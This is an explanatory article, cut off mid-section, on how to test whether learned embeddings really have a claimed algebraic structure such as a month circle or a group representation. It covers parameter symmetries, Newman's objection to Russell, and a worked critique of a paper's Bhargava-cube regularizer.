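# How to verify that a learned embedding has a claimed algebraic structure

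## What does it mean to say that an embedding has algebraic structure?

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, an image or a number, into lists of numbers. An embedding is one of these lists treated as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Embeddings have algebraic structure when their geometry matches the rules of some operation on the inputs, such as adding hours on a clock face or months on a calendar. Researchers have reported embeddings that form a circle or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), embeddings that rotate by a fixed angle when the input goes up by one, and embeddings that all satisfy the same polynomial equation. Such arrangements often arise as training adjusts the network's parameters to improve its outputs, without an engineer choosing where the points go.

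### From inputs to vectors

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer is a function that takes the vector from the layer before, typically multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) therefore describes deep learning as function composition. The output of an intermediate layer is usually called an activation.

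Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first step as a lookup. The model stores a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the row for "April" is that token's first embedding. In each later layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward block then adds the result of a computation on that one position. After eight layers, the vector at "April" therefore differs from its row in the matrix and depends on the sentence around it. A claim about "the embedding of April" can be checked only if it names a layer and, usually, a set of sentences.

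These vectors are long (one of OpenAI's text-embedding models returns 3,072 numbers for each text), but the embeddings of related inputs rarely spread out over all the available dimensions. They tend to lie on or near a latent manifold of much lower dimension. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space from close up, as the surface of the Earth does to someone walking on it. Curves, such as circles, are one-dimensional manifolds, and surfaces are two-dimensional ones. A torus is a surface on which each point corresponds to a pair of points, one from each of two circles. The manifold is called latent because researchers don't observe it directly. They infer it from a finite set of points, as when they infer a whole circle from the embeddings of the twelve months.

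Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them. For dates, the distance is the number of days by the shorter way round the calendar. They hypothesize that there is a continuous, one-to-one matching between those values and directions in the embedding space. If so, the embeddings must have the same topology as the concept. A concept with two ends, such as the years of the twentieth century, gives a curve with two ends, and a circular concept gives a closed loop. The loop can bend and stretch away from a perfect circle, but it can't break or cross itself.

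### Twelve months on a circle

Number the months from January = 1 to December = 12, and place month m on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 30m degrees:

e(m) = (cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

April then sits at 120°, at the point (−0.50, 0.87). December sits at 360°, which is the same as 0°, one step before January at 30°. A pair of coordinates that gives the cosine and sine of a quantity at a fixed period is called a Fourier feature. Here the period is twelve months.

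The operations "k months later", for k from 0 to 11, form a group, which means that they have four properties. Doing one and then another is the same as doing a single operation in the set. For example, five months later followed by nine months later is fourteen months later, which is two months later on a calendar without years. "Zero months later" changes nothing. Each operation has another that undoes it, as seven months undoes five. When three operations are done in a row, combining the first two or the last two first gives the same result. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein use the four quarter-turns of a square as their example and match them to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 under addition modulo 4, where only the remainder after division by 4 counts. The month operations match the numbers 0 to 11 under addition modulo 12 in the same way. Such a group is called cyclic, because repeating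 a single element, here "one month later", produces all the others.

*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) stresses that the definition of a group specifies how its elements combine but not what they are. Connecting a group to data requires a group action, a rule for how each group element moves the members of some set. For any group elements g and h and any member x of the set, applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying the combined element gh, so g·(h·x) = (gh)·x. In the group of month shifts, for example, the five-month shift takes November to April. The orbit of x is the set of all members that the group elements can move x to, so the orbit of any month under these shifts is all twelve months.

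When the action consists of multiplying vectors by matrices, it is a group representation. This is a map ρ that assigns an invertible matrix to each group element, such that

ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h)

For the months, ρ(1) is rotation by 30°. It sends the point (x, y) to (x cos 30° − y sin 30°, x sin 30° + y cos 30°), and if one puts in April's coordinates, out comes (−0.87, 0.50), which is May. Multiplying by the same matrix five times rotates by 150° and takes November, at 330°, to 480°, which is 120° and so April. Twelve multiplications make a full turn and give the identity matrix. That last condition is strict. A rotation by 31° would put May very nearly in the right place, but twelve of them overshoot the starting point by 12°, so 31° does not give a representation of the twelve-month group at all. (Machine-learning papers also use "representation" loosely, for any internal vector that carries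 information. A group representation is the narrower thing, an assignment of matrices.)

Two further terms describe functions, including the function that a network computes. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output by a matching transformation, and invariant if transforming its input changes nothing:

f(g·x) = ρ(g) f(x)  (equivariance)

f(g·x) = f(x)  (invariance)

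The placement of the months is equivariant, since e(m + k) = ρ(k) e(m). A month's distance from the centre of the circle is invariant, since every rotation preserves it. People often use "symmetry" to mean only that the output stays the same under some change, and *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) warns that this describes only invariance. Image networks have both properties. When a photograph is shifted to the left, the output of a convolutional layer, which applies one small filter at every position, shifts left by the same amount, while the final label "cat" should stay the same.

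### Claims about shape, operations and invariants

The claim that the months form a circle is about shape. It means that, in some plane through the embedding space, all twelve points lie at roughly the same distance from a common centre. A weaker version requires only a closed loop, which has one hole. Topologists count such holes with a Betti number. Taken literally, neither version specifies where each month lies.

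The claim that adding months corresponds to rotating is about an operation. It requires a single matrix to carry every month to the next, including December to January. Applying that matrix five times must give the five-month shift, and applying it twelve times must return every month to its starting point. A researcher could estimate the matrix from the steps between January and July, then predict August's position before checking it.

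An embedding can have the expected shape without supporting the expected operation. If the twelve months are placed on a perfect circle in alphabetical order, beginning with April, August and December, then going from January to February is a turn of 30° backwards and going from February to March is a turn of 120° forwards, so no single rotation advances every month by one. The reverse can also happen, with the operation present but the points not forming a plain circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports month circles in both word embeddings and large language models, and derives a formula in which each month's vector contains several sine-cosine pairs. The first pair completes one cycle per year, the second completes two, and so on, so when the month advances by one, the first pair turns by 30°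 and the second by 60°. Each pair rotates exactly as a group representation requires, but the points lie on a loop that extends through more than two dimensions. Modell and colleagues saw something similar in the language model Mistral 7B, where the months looked like a circle in a flat plot and a bent loop in a three-dimensional one.

To claim that an embedding has an invariant is to claim that some function of it takes the same value for all the inputs in question. For the months, that function is x² + y², which always equals 1. If the claim is right, the equation will also hold for embeddings that weren't used to find it. Because the group of shifts can carry any month to any other, a function that the shifts leave unchanged must have the same value for every month. Pairs of months have invariants too. The straight-line distance between two months on the circle depends only on the gap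 between them (0.52 for neighbours, 2 for January and July), so it stays the same when both months move forward by the same amount.

How much we learn from an invariant depends on the equation. Every point of the unit circle satisfies x² + y² = 1, including the point halfway between April and May. The equation cos 12θ = 1, where θ is the angle of the point, holds only at the twelve month positions. It can be written as a polynomial equation of degree twelve in x and y, and rotating the months by 15° changes its left side to −1. The least informative relations hold for reasons unrelated to the subject being studied. For example, the OpenAI embeddings that Modell and colleagues studied all have length 1, so they satisfy the polynomial identity that the squares of their 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, whether the text is a recipe or a date.

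### Imposed, present and used

Any of these claims can be true regardless of where the structure came from and whether the network uses it. Structure is imposed when the loss (the score that training reduces), the training targets or the architecture forces or rewards it. An engineer could write the twelve month positions into the network as constants, or add a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between ρ(1)e(m) and e(m + 1). Building symmetries into the layers is also common. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein explain that this restricts the network to learning functions that respect the symmetry, which can make learning more efficient when data are scarce.

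Structure is present when it shows up in measurements of the embeddings, whatever its cause. It is used when the model's later computation depends on it. Suppose a network's embeddings place the twelve months on a perfect circle in two coordinates, but the next layer multiplies those coordinates by zero and answers calendar questions from a memorised table of 144 sums, one for each pair of month and shift. The circle is present, and may well be imposed, but it is not used, because the network would give the same answers without it.

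A network that rotated vectors would give those same 144 answers, so we can't tell the two apart from their outputs alone. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Safety researchers care about this difference because they can rely on an account of a model's internals to predict and control the model only if the model works that way.

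Neuroscientists and philosophers have made similar distinctions for brains. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates internal states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. When someone watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction, many neural signals carry information about the motion, but perhaps only some of them affect the judgement. Finding usable information supports what Baker and colleagues call a "how possibly" explanation, which describes how the system could do the task. Evidence about causes is needed for a "how actually" explanation, which describes how the system does it.

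A recurring tool in this work is the probe, a small model that a researcher fits to activations to read out some property of the input. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives linear classifiers and shallow neural networks as the usual choices. For the months, one could collect activations from many sentences that mention a month, fit a matrix that maps each activation for month m to the coordinates (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), and test it on sentences left out of the fitting. Fitting and running the probe does not change the network. The type of probe limits which properties it can extract. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, as Baker and colleagues note, but in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

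An intervention changes the activations during a run to see how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues write it as a difference in F, some output of the model such as its score for the word "June". They set one internal vector to a new value, hold everything else that feeds into the output fixed, and subtract the original F from the new one. The new value comes from a run on another input in patching, and is zero or an average in ablation. With the months, a researcher might ask the model what comes two months after April, rotate the vector for April by 30° in the plane of the circle, and see whether the answer moves from June to July.

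*The World Inside Neural Networks* gives a simple example. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The image embeddings lay along a curve, ordered by the car's position. When the researchers fitted a smooth curve to these points and moved an activation along it, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they instead moved the activation in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere.

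A claim that a model uses a structure must also specify the task it is used for. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform a stated task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes her criterion but objects that tying the definition to tasks makes it less general. The restriction seems hard to avoid for the months, because a model could use a circle to answer "five months after November" but not to spell "November".

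## Why is it not enough that a structure can be found?

Saying that twelve embeddings form a circle or a group means matching them to the elements of a mathematical object. If nothing restricts the matching, one always exists, whatever the network has learned. Correct behaviour doesn't prove that the embeddings have the claimed structure either, because networks that compute exactly the same function can have very different geometries.

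### Four arbitrary points that form a group

Take four vectors in the plane with no pattern to them: (1, 2), (3, 1), (5, 5) and (−4, 0). Label them 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, write f(i) for the point with label i, and define a product on the points by adding their labels modulo 4:

f(i) ⊕ f(j) = f(i + j mod 4)

To multiply (5, 5) by (−4, 0), add their labels, 2 and 3, to get 5, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer is (3, 1). This product obeys every group law. Multiplying by (1, 2), the point labelled 0, changes nothing. The points (3, 1) and (−4, 0) are inverses of each other, and (5, 5) is its own inverse. A product of three points is the same whichever two we multiply first, because its label is always the remainder of the sum of all three labels.

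None of this used the coordinates. The procedure is called transport of structure, because the labelling carries the addition of the integers over to the points. It works for any n points, any group with n elements, and any labelling. There are 24 ways to label four points, and they give twelve different multiplication tables. A second group with four elements, in which every element undoes itself, gives four more. These four points therefore carry sixteen group structures, and saying that they "form a group" doesn't specify which one.

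The statement gains content if the operation has to be a group representation, with a single matrix moving each point to the next. In the plane, a matrix that sends (1, 2) to (3, 1) and (3, 1) to (5, 5) has no freedom left. Since (5, 5) is twice (1, 2) plus (3, 1), the matrix must send it to twice (3, 1) plus (5, 5), which is (11, 7) and not (−4, 0). Relabelling doesn't help. A two-by-two matrix that cycles through four different points must turn every vector into its negative when applied twice, so the points would have to be two pairs of opposites, and very few sets of four points are. (The same requirement is much weaker in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a few points leave most of the matrix free.)

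### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman made this point about physics in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman explained that two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. His example is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and nobody else is acquainted. If each person is drawn as a dot and each acquaintance as a line, the diagram is a ring.

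Suppose we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure. Any collection with the right number of members meets that description, because we can list whatever pairs we need and call the list a relation, as Russell's own definition allowed. For example, four strangers form a ring if we list the right four pairs. So we know only how many things the world contains.

Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928 that his own claims that only structure is known were "either false or trivial". Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks that Russell conceded less than he seems to. On this reading, Russell's theory required events to have a well-ordering, which is an order in which every nonempty subset has a first member. If there are infinitely many events, their number alone does not determine which well-ordering they have. Even if this reading is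 right, it doesn't help someone studying twelve months or fifty thousand tokens, because all well-orderings of a finite set have the same structure.

Newman anticipated the objection that a list of pairs is not a real relation, and he answered it with an example. Four objects are named a, α, β and γ, and a relation links a to each of the others, with no other links. Defined by a list, this relation looks fictitious, but "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real, if trivial, relation that links exactly the same pairs. Similarly, a researcher with enough freedom can write down a genuine formula, such as a high-degree polynomial, that links exactly the pairs of embedding vectors a hypothesis requires.

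Russell's defenders therefore need a way to separate important relations from trivial ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes a proposal by Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi to count only properties and relations that are natural or causally significant. William Demopoulos objected that a theory can make significant claims about non-natural relations too. Newman held that a statement about structure is important only when it concerns "a given, definite, relation". This condition is hard to meet for events that nobody perceives, but much easier for embeddings, because we can specify the distance between two vectors, or the effect of a particular matrix, in advance and then measure it.

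### Relations that the system responds to

Specifying a relation in advance doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Shea agrees that isomorphisms, which are one-to-one matchings that preserve structure, are far too easy to find when any relation among the internal states will do. He argues that an isomorphism helps determine what a system represents only if the system uses it, so it must first be usable. It is usable only if later processing responds systematically to the relation among the internal states and the matching relation in the world is relevant to what the system does.

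Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. While the rat rests, these cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, and evidence suggests that the rat uses these sequences to plan its path. The tendency of two cells to activate each other therefore represents how close their locations are, and the rat's planning depends on it. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and we could rank the calls to match how far off the ground each predator is usually found. This ranking is a structural match, but a monkey that hears the eagle call reacts without comparing it with the other calls, so the ranking explains nothing about the monkeys' behaviour.

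*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's test to language models and separates two easily confused questions. The first is whether the internal structure affects later processing. Shea's example of a structure that doesn't is a pattern in the colours of neurons, which could match something in the world without affecting any other neuron. The second is whether the model's success at a task depends on how well the structure matches its target. The answer can be yes to the first and no to the second. Suppose a model's month vectors lie on a circle in alphabetical order, and later layers use the angles to sort month names. The angles affect the output, but the model's success at calendar arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

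Shea's requirement rules out most accidental matches, but nobody can check it by looking at the vectors alone, because it concerns what the rest of the system does with them. Experiments on the rest of the system also need to restrict the maps involved, because an unrestricted nonlinear map can align a network with almost any algorithm.

### One function, many geometries

Perhaps a network's behaviour could do the restricting instead. If only one internal geometry were compatible with perfect calendar arithmetic, a perfect score would be good evidence for that geometry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed how far this is from being true in the simplest networks that have a hidden layer. In a two-layer linear network, a matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and a second matrix W₂ turns h into the output. Choose any invertible matrix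 Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is now

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is what it was before, for every possible input. The hidden vector, however, has changed from h to Qh.

Suppose that the hidden vectors place the twelve months on a circle, and that Q shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its size. The circle becomes a thin ellipse. January and July were 2 apart, as were April and October, but these distances are now about 1.7 and 1.0. The claim that the months lie on a circle is now false, although the network's behaviour has not changed. The claim about the operation is still true, because a linear change of coordinates preserves group representations even when it changes distances. The matrix Qρ(1)Q⁻¹ still carries each month to the next and returns it to its starting point after twelve steps.

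Researchers often summarise the geometry of a layer in a similarity matrix, whose entries are the dot products of each pair of inputs' hidden vectors. Stretching the hidden vectors changes this matrix, although rotating them all together does not. If a linear network has more hidden neurons than it needs, and its inputs vary in ways that are irrelevant to the task, its hidden vectors can change in ways that go well beyond stretching while the network still solves the task. Braun and colleagues found a network that correctly learns where items belong in a hierarchy, but whose hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant. Its similarity matrix is highly structured, but that structure is unrelated to the hierarchy.

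They did much the same to a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set. This condition is looser than preserving the exact outputs, but a researcher who checks only accuracy would be relying on it.

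Conversely, changing W₂ while keeping W₁ fixed changes the function the network computes but not its hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues therefore call function and representation doubly dissociable, meaning that each can vary while the other stays fixed.

### Adding, copying and scaling neurons

Modern networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, which blocks most choices of Q. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied how much freedom is left in networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result to the output through its readout weights. A parameter symmetry is a change to these weights and biases that leaves the output the same for every input. The literature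 contains a long catalogue of these symmetries, and Theiss and colleagues proved that all those in their version of the catalogue act on the hidden layer through three operations and their inverses.

Scaling is easiest to see with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its readout weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but makes the neuron contribute 100 times as much to the similarity matrix. Duplication replaces a neuron with two copies that each have half its readout weights, which doubles its contribution. Addition introduces neurons whose readout weights are zero or whose effects on the output cancel. These neurons can respond to the input in ways that none of the original neurons did.

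Theiss and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the exclusive-or task (XOR). The inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), and the correct label is 1 if the two signs differ and 0 if they match. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU neurons each, from random starting weights, and 296 of them reached a negligible error. These fell into six types of solution, which form two families of 140 and 156 networks. A typical member of each family computes one of these functions:

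|x₂ − x₁|/√2 − 1/√2

1/√2 − |x₁ + x₂|/√2

Both kinds of network give about +0.71 for inputs labelled 1 and −0.71 for inputs labelled 0. Their outputs differ elsewhere (at the origin one gives −0.71 and the other +0.71), but no test of outputs on the four XOR points can distinguish them. In the hidden layer of the first kind, the two inputs with matching signs share a single vector, and the two with differing signs have vectors a distance of 2 apart. In the second kind, the inputs with differing signs share a vector instead. Ordinary training alone produced these two geometries for the same behaviour on the data.

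We can make a network of the first kind resemble the second without changing its output for any input. To do this, we copy the second network's two hidden neurons into the first, multiply their incoming weights by 10 and set their readout weights to zero. Inputs with matching signs, which used to coincide, are now 20 apart, while those with differing signs are still only 2 apart. Anyone who inferred the computation from these distances would wrongly conclude that the network merges inputs with differing signs.

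Theiss and colleagues generalize this by writing a ReLU network's similarity matrix as the sum of an essential part and an auxiliary part. The essential part comes from neurons whose switching boundaries (the lines or planes where a neuron turns on) show up in the network's function. Every equivalent network in the catalogue has at least one neuron on each of these boundaries. The auxiliary part, which is present but not used, comes from neurons that have no net effect of this kind, such as the two in the example above.

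A larger hidden layer has room for more auxiliary neurons. Theiss and colleagues fixed a reference similarity matrix and asked how strongly the matrix of an equivalent network could correlate with it. Adding neurons widens the range of possible correlations until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. If no input is a weighted average of the others (allowing negative weights), the limits are −1 and 1. For P such inputs, a ReLU network can come as close to those limits as we like with at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 hidden neurons beyond the minimum needed to compute its function. For twelve months that is 65 extra neurons, so a network that computes the number of letters in each month's name could have a similarity matrix that correlates almost perfectly with that of a calendar circle.

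These theorems establish only what is possible and don't show what training tends to produce. Theiss and colleagues also don't claim that their catalogue covers every pair of networks that compute the same function, and they analyze only networks with one hidden layer. Deeper networks have more symmetries, so if anything the results understate the freedom.

### When small weights settle the geometry

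A criterion besides the function might still pick out one geometry. Theiss and colleagues consider, among networks that compute the same function, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. That network has no auxiliary neurons, because they would add to the sum and contribute nothing to the output. Minimizing the sum also fixes the scaling of each neuron's weights. For example, a neuron whose incoming weights have length 1 and whose readout weights have length 4 adds 1 + 16 = 17 to the sum. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the readout weights reduces this to 4 + 4 = 8, the lowest value any scaling can give. At the minimum, each feature's weight in the similarity matrix equals the size of its contribution to the function, so the geometry reflects the computation.

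This minimum gives a unique similarity matrix under three conditions. The hidden layer must be wide enough to compute the function without auxiliary neurons, the contributions of the essential boundaries must be linearly independent, and the nonlinear function must treat positive and negative numbers differently, unlike the absolute value. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions, so each has a single minimum-norm geometry that stays the same however many neurons we add. The two families still have different geometries because they compute different functions.

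Braun and colleagues had found the same remedy for linear networks, but the geometry it gives depends on which quantity is minimised. On the hierarchy task, minimising the weights gives a unique similarity matrix that mixes the hierarchy with accidental similarities among the inputs. Minimising the hidden activations and the readout weights gives a different matrix, also unique, that reflects only the hierarchy.

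Whether a given trained network is near either minimum is an empirical question. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, pushes in that direction. So does noise in the weights during training, since Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks most robust to such noise are exactly those with small hidden activations and readouts. Good performance on new data is not evidence that a network is near a minimum, because their linear networks can perform well with almost any hidden geometry. Robustness to noisy inputs is hardly better evidence.

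### What a testable claim has to specify

Any twelve distinct activation vectors can be mapped to a circle, because a lookup table is a map. To make a claim that could be false, a researcher has to fix the labelling before looking at the vectors. There are 479,001,600 ways to assign twelve months to twelve points, and even a circle in alphabetical order passes every test of rotation if the months can be relabelled afterwards. The claim must also name the layer, the relation and the maps allowed, as in "at layer 8, in one plane, a single rotation carries each month to the next". Finally, the researcher needs a baseline, such as running the same procedure with the month names shuffled. If it finds an equally good circle, the fit comes from the flexibility of the procedure.

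A close match between similarity matrices doesn't show that the network uses the circle, because a neuron whose readout weights are zero counts towards the similarity matrix as much as a neuron that determines the output.

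## What does it show when the training loss imposes the structure?

A researcher can encourage embeddings to have a particular structure by adding a penalty to the training loss. Finding the structure afterwards mainly shows that the optimiser worked. Further comparisons are needed to show that the structure improved the network, or that the network uses it. A low penalty doesn't always show that the structure is present, because many penalties can fall to zero without shaping the embeddings at all.

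### A number-theoretic penalty for handwritten digits

In *Bhargava Cube–Inspired Quadratic Regularization for Structured Neural Embeddings*, Sairam and Kulkarni (2025) trained a network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9. A fully connected encoder turns the 784 pixels of each image into a vector z of three numbers, and a fully connected classifier predicts the digit from z.

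The unusual part is the regulariser, an extra term in the loss that is meant to favour some solutions over others. It uses three quadratic functions of the embedding, for k = 1, 2 and 3:

Q_k(z) = zᵀA_k z + b_kᵀz + c_k

Training adjusts the symmetric matrix A_k, the vector b_k and the number c_k together with the network's weights. Each function has a discriminant, a number computed from its coefficients (for ax² + bxy + cy² it is b² − 4ac). The penalty is the squared difference between the two sides of this equation, averaged over a batch of images and added up over the possible choices of indices:

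disc(Q₁ ∘ Q₂) = disc(Q₁) · disc(Q₂) · disc(Q₃)²

The operation ∘ composes two forms into a third. The total loss is L_task + λL_quad, where L_task penalises wrong or low-confidence digit predictions, L_quad is the new penalty and λ sets its weight. Sairam and Kulkarni attribute the equation to the number theorist Manjul Bhargava's work on cubes of integers. They conclude that their network learns "an interpretable manifold with verifiable algebraic properties".

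Their evidence is an accuracy comparison and a scatter plot. The network with the penalty classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.15% for an otherwise identical network without it. The scatter plot shows the test images' embeddings, with each digit forming its own cluster.

The gap in accuracy is 31 images out of 10,000 (54 errors against 85). Sairam and Kulkarni call it statistically significant without reporting a test. On the image counts alone they are right, since the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors even if the two networks had no errors in common. But that calculation covers only these two trained networks. Copies of the same network that start from different random weights will usually differ in accuracy too, so one run with the penalty and one without can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the starting weights. Ten runs of each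 would do this much better.

The clusters are weaker evidence still. The network without the penalty also compresses every image into three numbers and classifies more than 99% of the images correctly, so its embeddings must also keep the ten digits apart, although Sairam and Kulkarni do not plot those embeddings. Digits can form ten neat clusters whether or not their embeddings satisfy any polynomial equation.

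The obvious test of the algebraic claim is to measure the residual, the difference between the two sides of the equation, on test images, but Sairam and Kulkarni do not report it. A small residual would also need a baseline, with the coefficients refitted to the embeddings of the network trained without the penalty, because a flexible family of equations will nearly fit almost anything. A quadratic function of three variables has ten coefficients, so some quadratic surface passes through any nine points in space. A cubic function has twenty, so some cubic surface passes through any nineteen. If each digit forms a tight cluster, some cubic surface will therefore pass through all ten cluster centres, wherever training puts them. Sairam and Kulkarni also did not try any intervention to test whether the classifier uses the relation.

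### What Bhargava proved

It helps to check the equation itself before testing whether the embeddings satisfy it. A binary quadratic form is an expression ax² + bxy + cy² with integer coefficients, such as x² + y². Replacing x with x + y turns x² + y² into x² + 2xy + 2y², which has different coefficients but the same discriminant, −4. Two forms are equivalent if a substitution like this one, given by an integer matrix with determinant 1, turns one into the other. Equivalent forms belong to the same class.

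In 1801 Gauss showed how to compose two forms of the same discriminant D into a third, provided that the coefficients of each have no common factor. The classes of such forms then make up a group. Chinta and Nair (2026), in *Explicit composition identities for higher composition laws*, give the simplest and oldest example:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac + bd)² + (ad − bc)²

The product of two values of x² + y² is also a value of x² + y². All three forms in a composition have discriminant D by definition, so composing two forms cannot change the discriminant.

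Bhargava (2001), in *Higher Composition Laws*, a doctoral thesis, found a new way to describe this group. Put eight integers at the corners of a cube, with a, b, c and d on the front face and e, f, g and h behind them. There are three ways to slice the cube into two halves, and each half is a two-by-two matrix. If the halves are M and N, the slicing gives the form

Q(x, y) = −det(Mx − Ny)

Bhargava proved that the three forms from one cube have the same discriminant D. If their coefficients have no common factors, their classes add up to zero, the identity element of Gauss's group. The published version, *Higher composition laws. I* (2004), which Sairam and Kulkarni cite, contains the same result.

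The cube with a to h equal to 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and −1 has a front face M with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a back face N with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Then Mx − Ny has rows (−y, x) and (x, y), and its determinant is −y² − x², so the form is x² + y². The other two slicings give the same pair of matrices, so all three forms are x² + y² and D = −4. By the identity above, composing x² + y² with itself gives x² + y², so the left side of Sairam and Kulkarni's equation is −4, but the right side is (−4)(−4)(−4)² = 256.

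The symmetry of this cube is not to blame. The cube 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, −1, 1, −3 gives three different forms:

x² + 5y²,  2x² + 2xy + 3y²,  2x² − 2xy + 3y²

All three have discriminant −20, so the equation would require −20 = 160,000. For any cube, the left side is D and the right side is D⁴, so they are equal only when D is 0 or 1.

Sairam and Kulkarni depart from the theorem in other ways too. They say a cube determines eight quadratic forms, whereas Bhargava's construction gives three. Their own functions have three variables, real coefficients and extra linear and constant terms, so Gauss's composition doesn't apply to them, and Sairam and Kulkarni leave ∘ as an unspecified bilinear operation. Bhargava's *Higher composition laws II* does give a composition law for quadratic forms in three variables, but it acts on pairs of forms and comes from 2 × 3 × 3 boxes of integers.

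A genuine composition identity can be the basis of a substantial claim about embeddings. On the calendar circle, April is (−0.50, 0.87) and June is (−1, 0). If (a, b) is April and (c, d) is June, then (ac + bd, ad − bc) is (0.50, 0.87). That point is at 60°, the rotation for two months, which is the gap between April and June. The identity therefore corresponds to an operation on months, and a researcher could test it on pairs of months left out of training. Sairam and Kulkarni don't propose an operation on handwritten digits that their equation could correspond to.

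### A penalty that cannot reach the embeddings

As written, this equation doesn't constrain the embeddings, although an equation can be a useful training constraint even if the theorem behind it is false. The discriminant of x² + y² is −4 whatever the values of x and y. Similarly, disc(Q_k) depends on A_k, b_k and c_k but not on the embedding. Every image in a batch therefore contributes the same number to the penalty, and changing the encoder can't change that number. If Q_k(z) instead means the value of the form for a given image, it is a single number and has no discriminant.

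The loss that Sairam and Kulkarni print does not keep the embeddings near a surface defined by discriminant identities, although they write that minimising its penalty term does. Training changes each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes, and the penalty contributes zero to the gradient for every weight in the encoder and the classifier.

The size of the network is consistent with this reading. Sairam and Kulkarni report a total of 1,181,928 adjustable numbers, but the layers they list contain only 1,181,901. The remaining 27 are exactly enough for three 3 × 3 matrices, which is what we would expect if the network stored A₁, A₂ and A₃ once and used them for every image.

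If the model was trained with the printed loss, something else must explain the gain of 0.31 percentage points, such as different random starting weights. Or the code may compute something different from the equation. The paper gives little basis for choosing between these explanations, because it gives no value for λ and its description of the training procedure mentions only the ordinary classification loss.

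The penalty also has a trivial solution that doesn't require the intended structure. If all the coefficients of the three functions are zero, every discriminant is zero and so are both sides of the equation, which gives a perfect score on the penalty for any embeddings. The rest of the loss doesn't penalise this solution, because the classifier never uses the three functions. The optimiser, AdamW, may even move the coefficients towards zero, since it normally shrinks the numbers it adjusts by a small fraction at every step.

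Suppose we repair the loss by making it depend on z, with fixed coefficients that can't vanish. For example, we could ask the embeddings to lie on a cone and penalise the average of

(z₁² + z₂² − z₃²)²

This penalty has a different loophole. If the encoder halves every embedding, the penalty falls to a sixteenth of its value, and if the classifier also doubles the weights it applies to z, every prediction stays the same. Repeating these two changes brings the penalty as close to zero as we like, although the embeddings keep their shape and, relative to their size, are no closer to the cone. To prevent this, a researcher can hold the average length of the embeddings fixed during training, or divide the penalty by the fourth power of that length.

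Penalties for operations have similar loopholes. The penalty on the distance between ρ(1)e(m) and e(m + 1), meant to make the months rotate, is zero if all twelve months sit at the centre of the circle (the same kind of collapse can also produce a false pass on a test for symmetry). The task usually prevents a complete collapse, because a network can't answer questions about months that it can't tell apart, but the embeddings can still shrink, which lowers the penalty.

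### Laws that hold by construction

Structure built into a network's design can be both exact and useful. In *Transport of Algebraic Structure to Latent Embeddings*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2024) worked with embeddings of shapes. Shapes can be combined by union (everything in either shape) and intersection (everything in both). They wanted to compute the embedding of a union directly from the embeddings of the two shapes, in a way that respects the laws of sets. For example, A ∪ B and B ∪ A should always give the same embedding.

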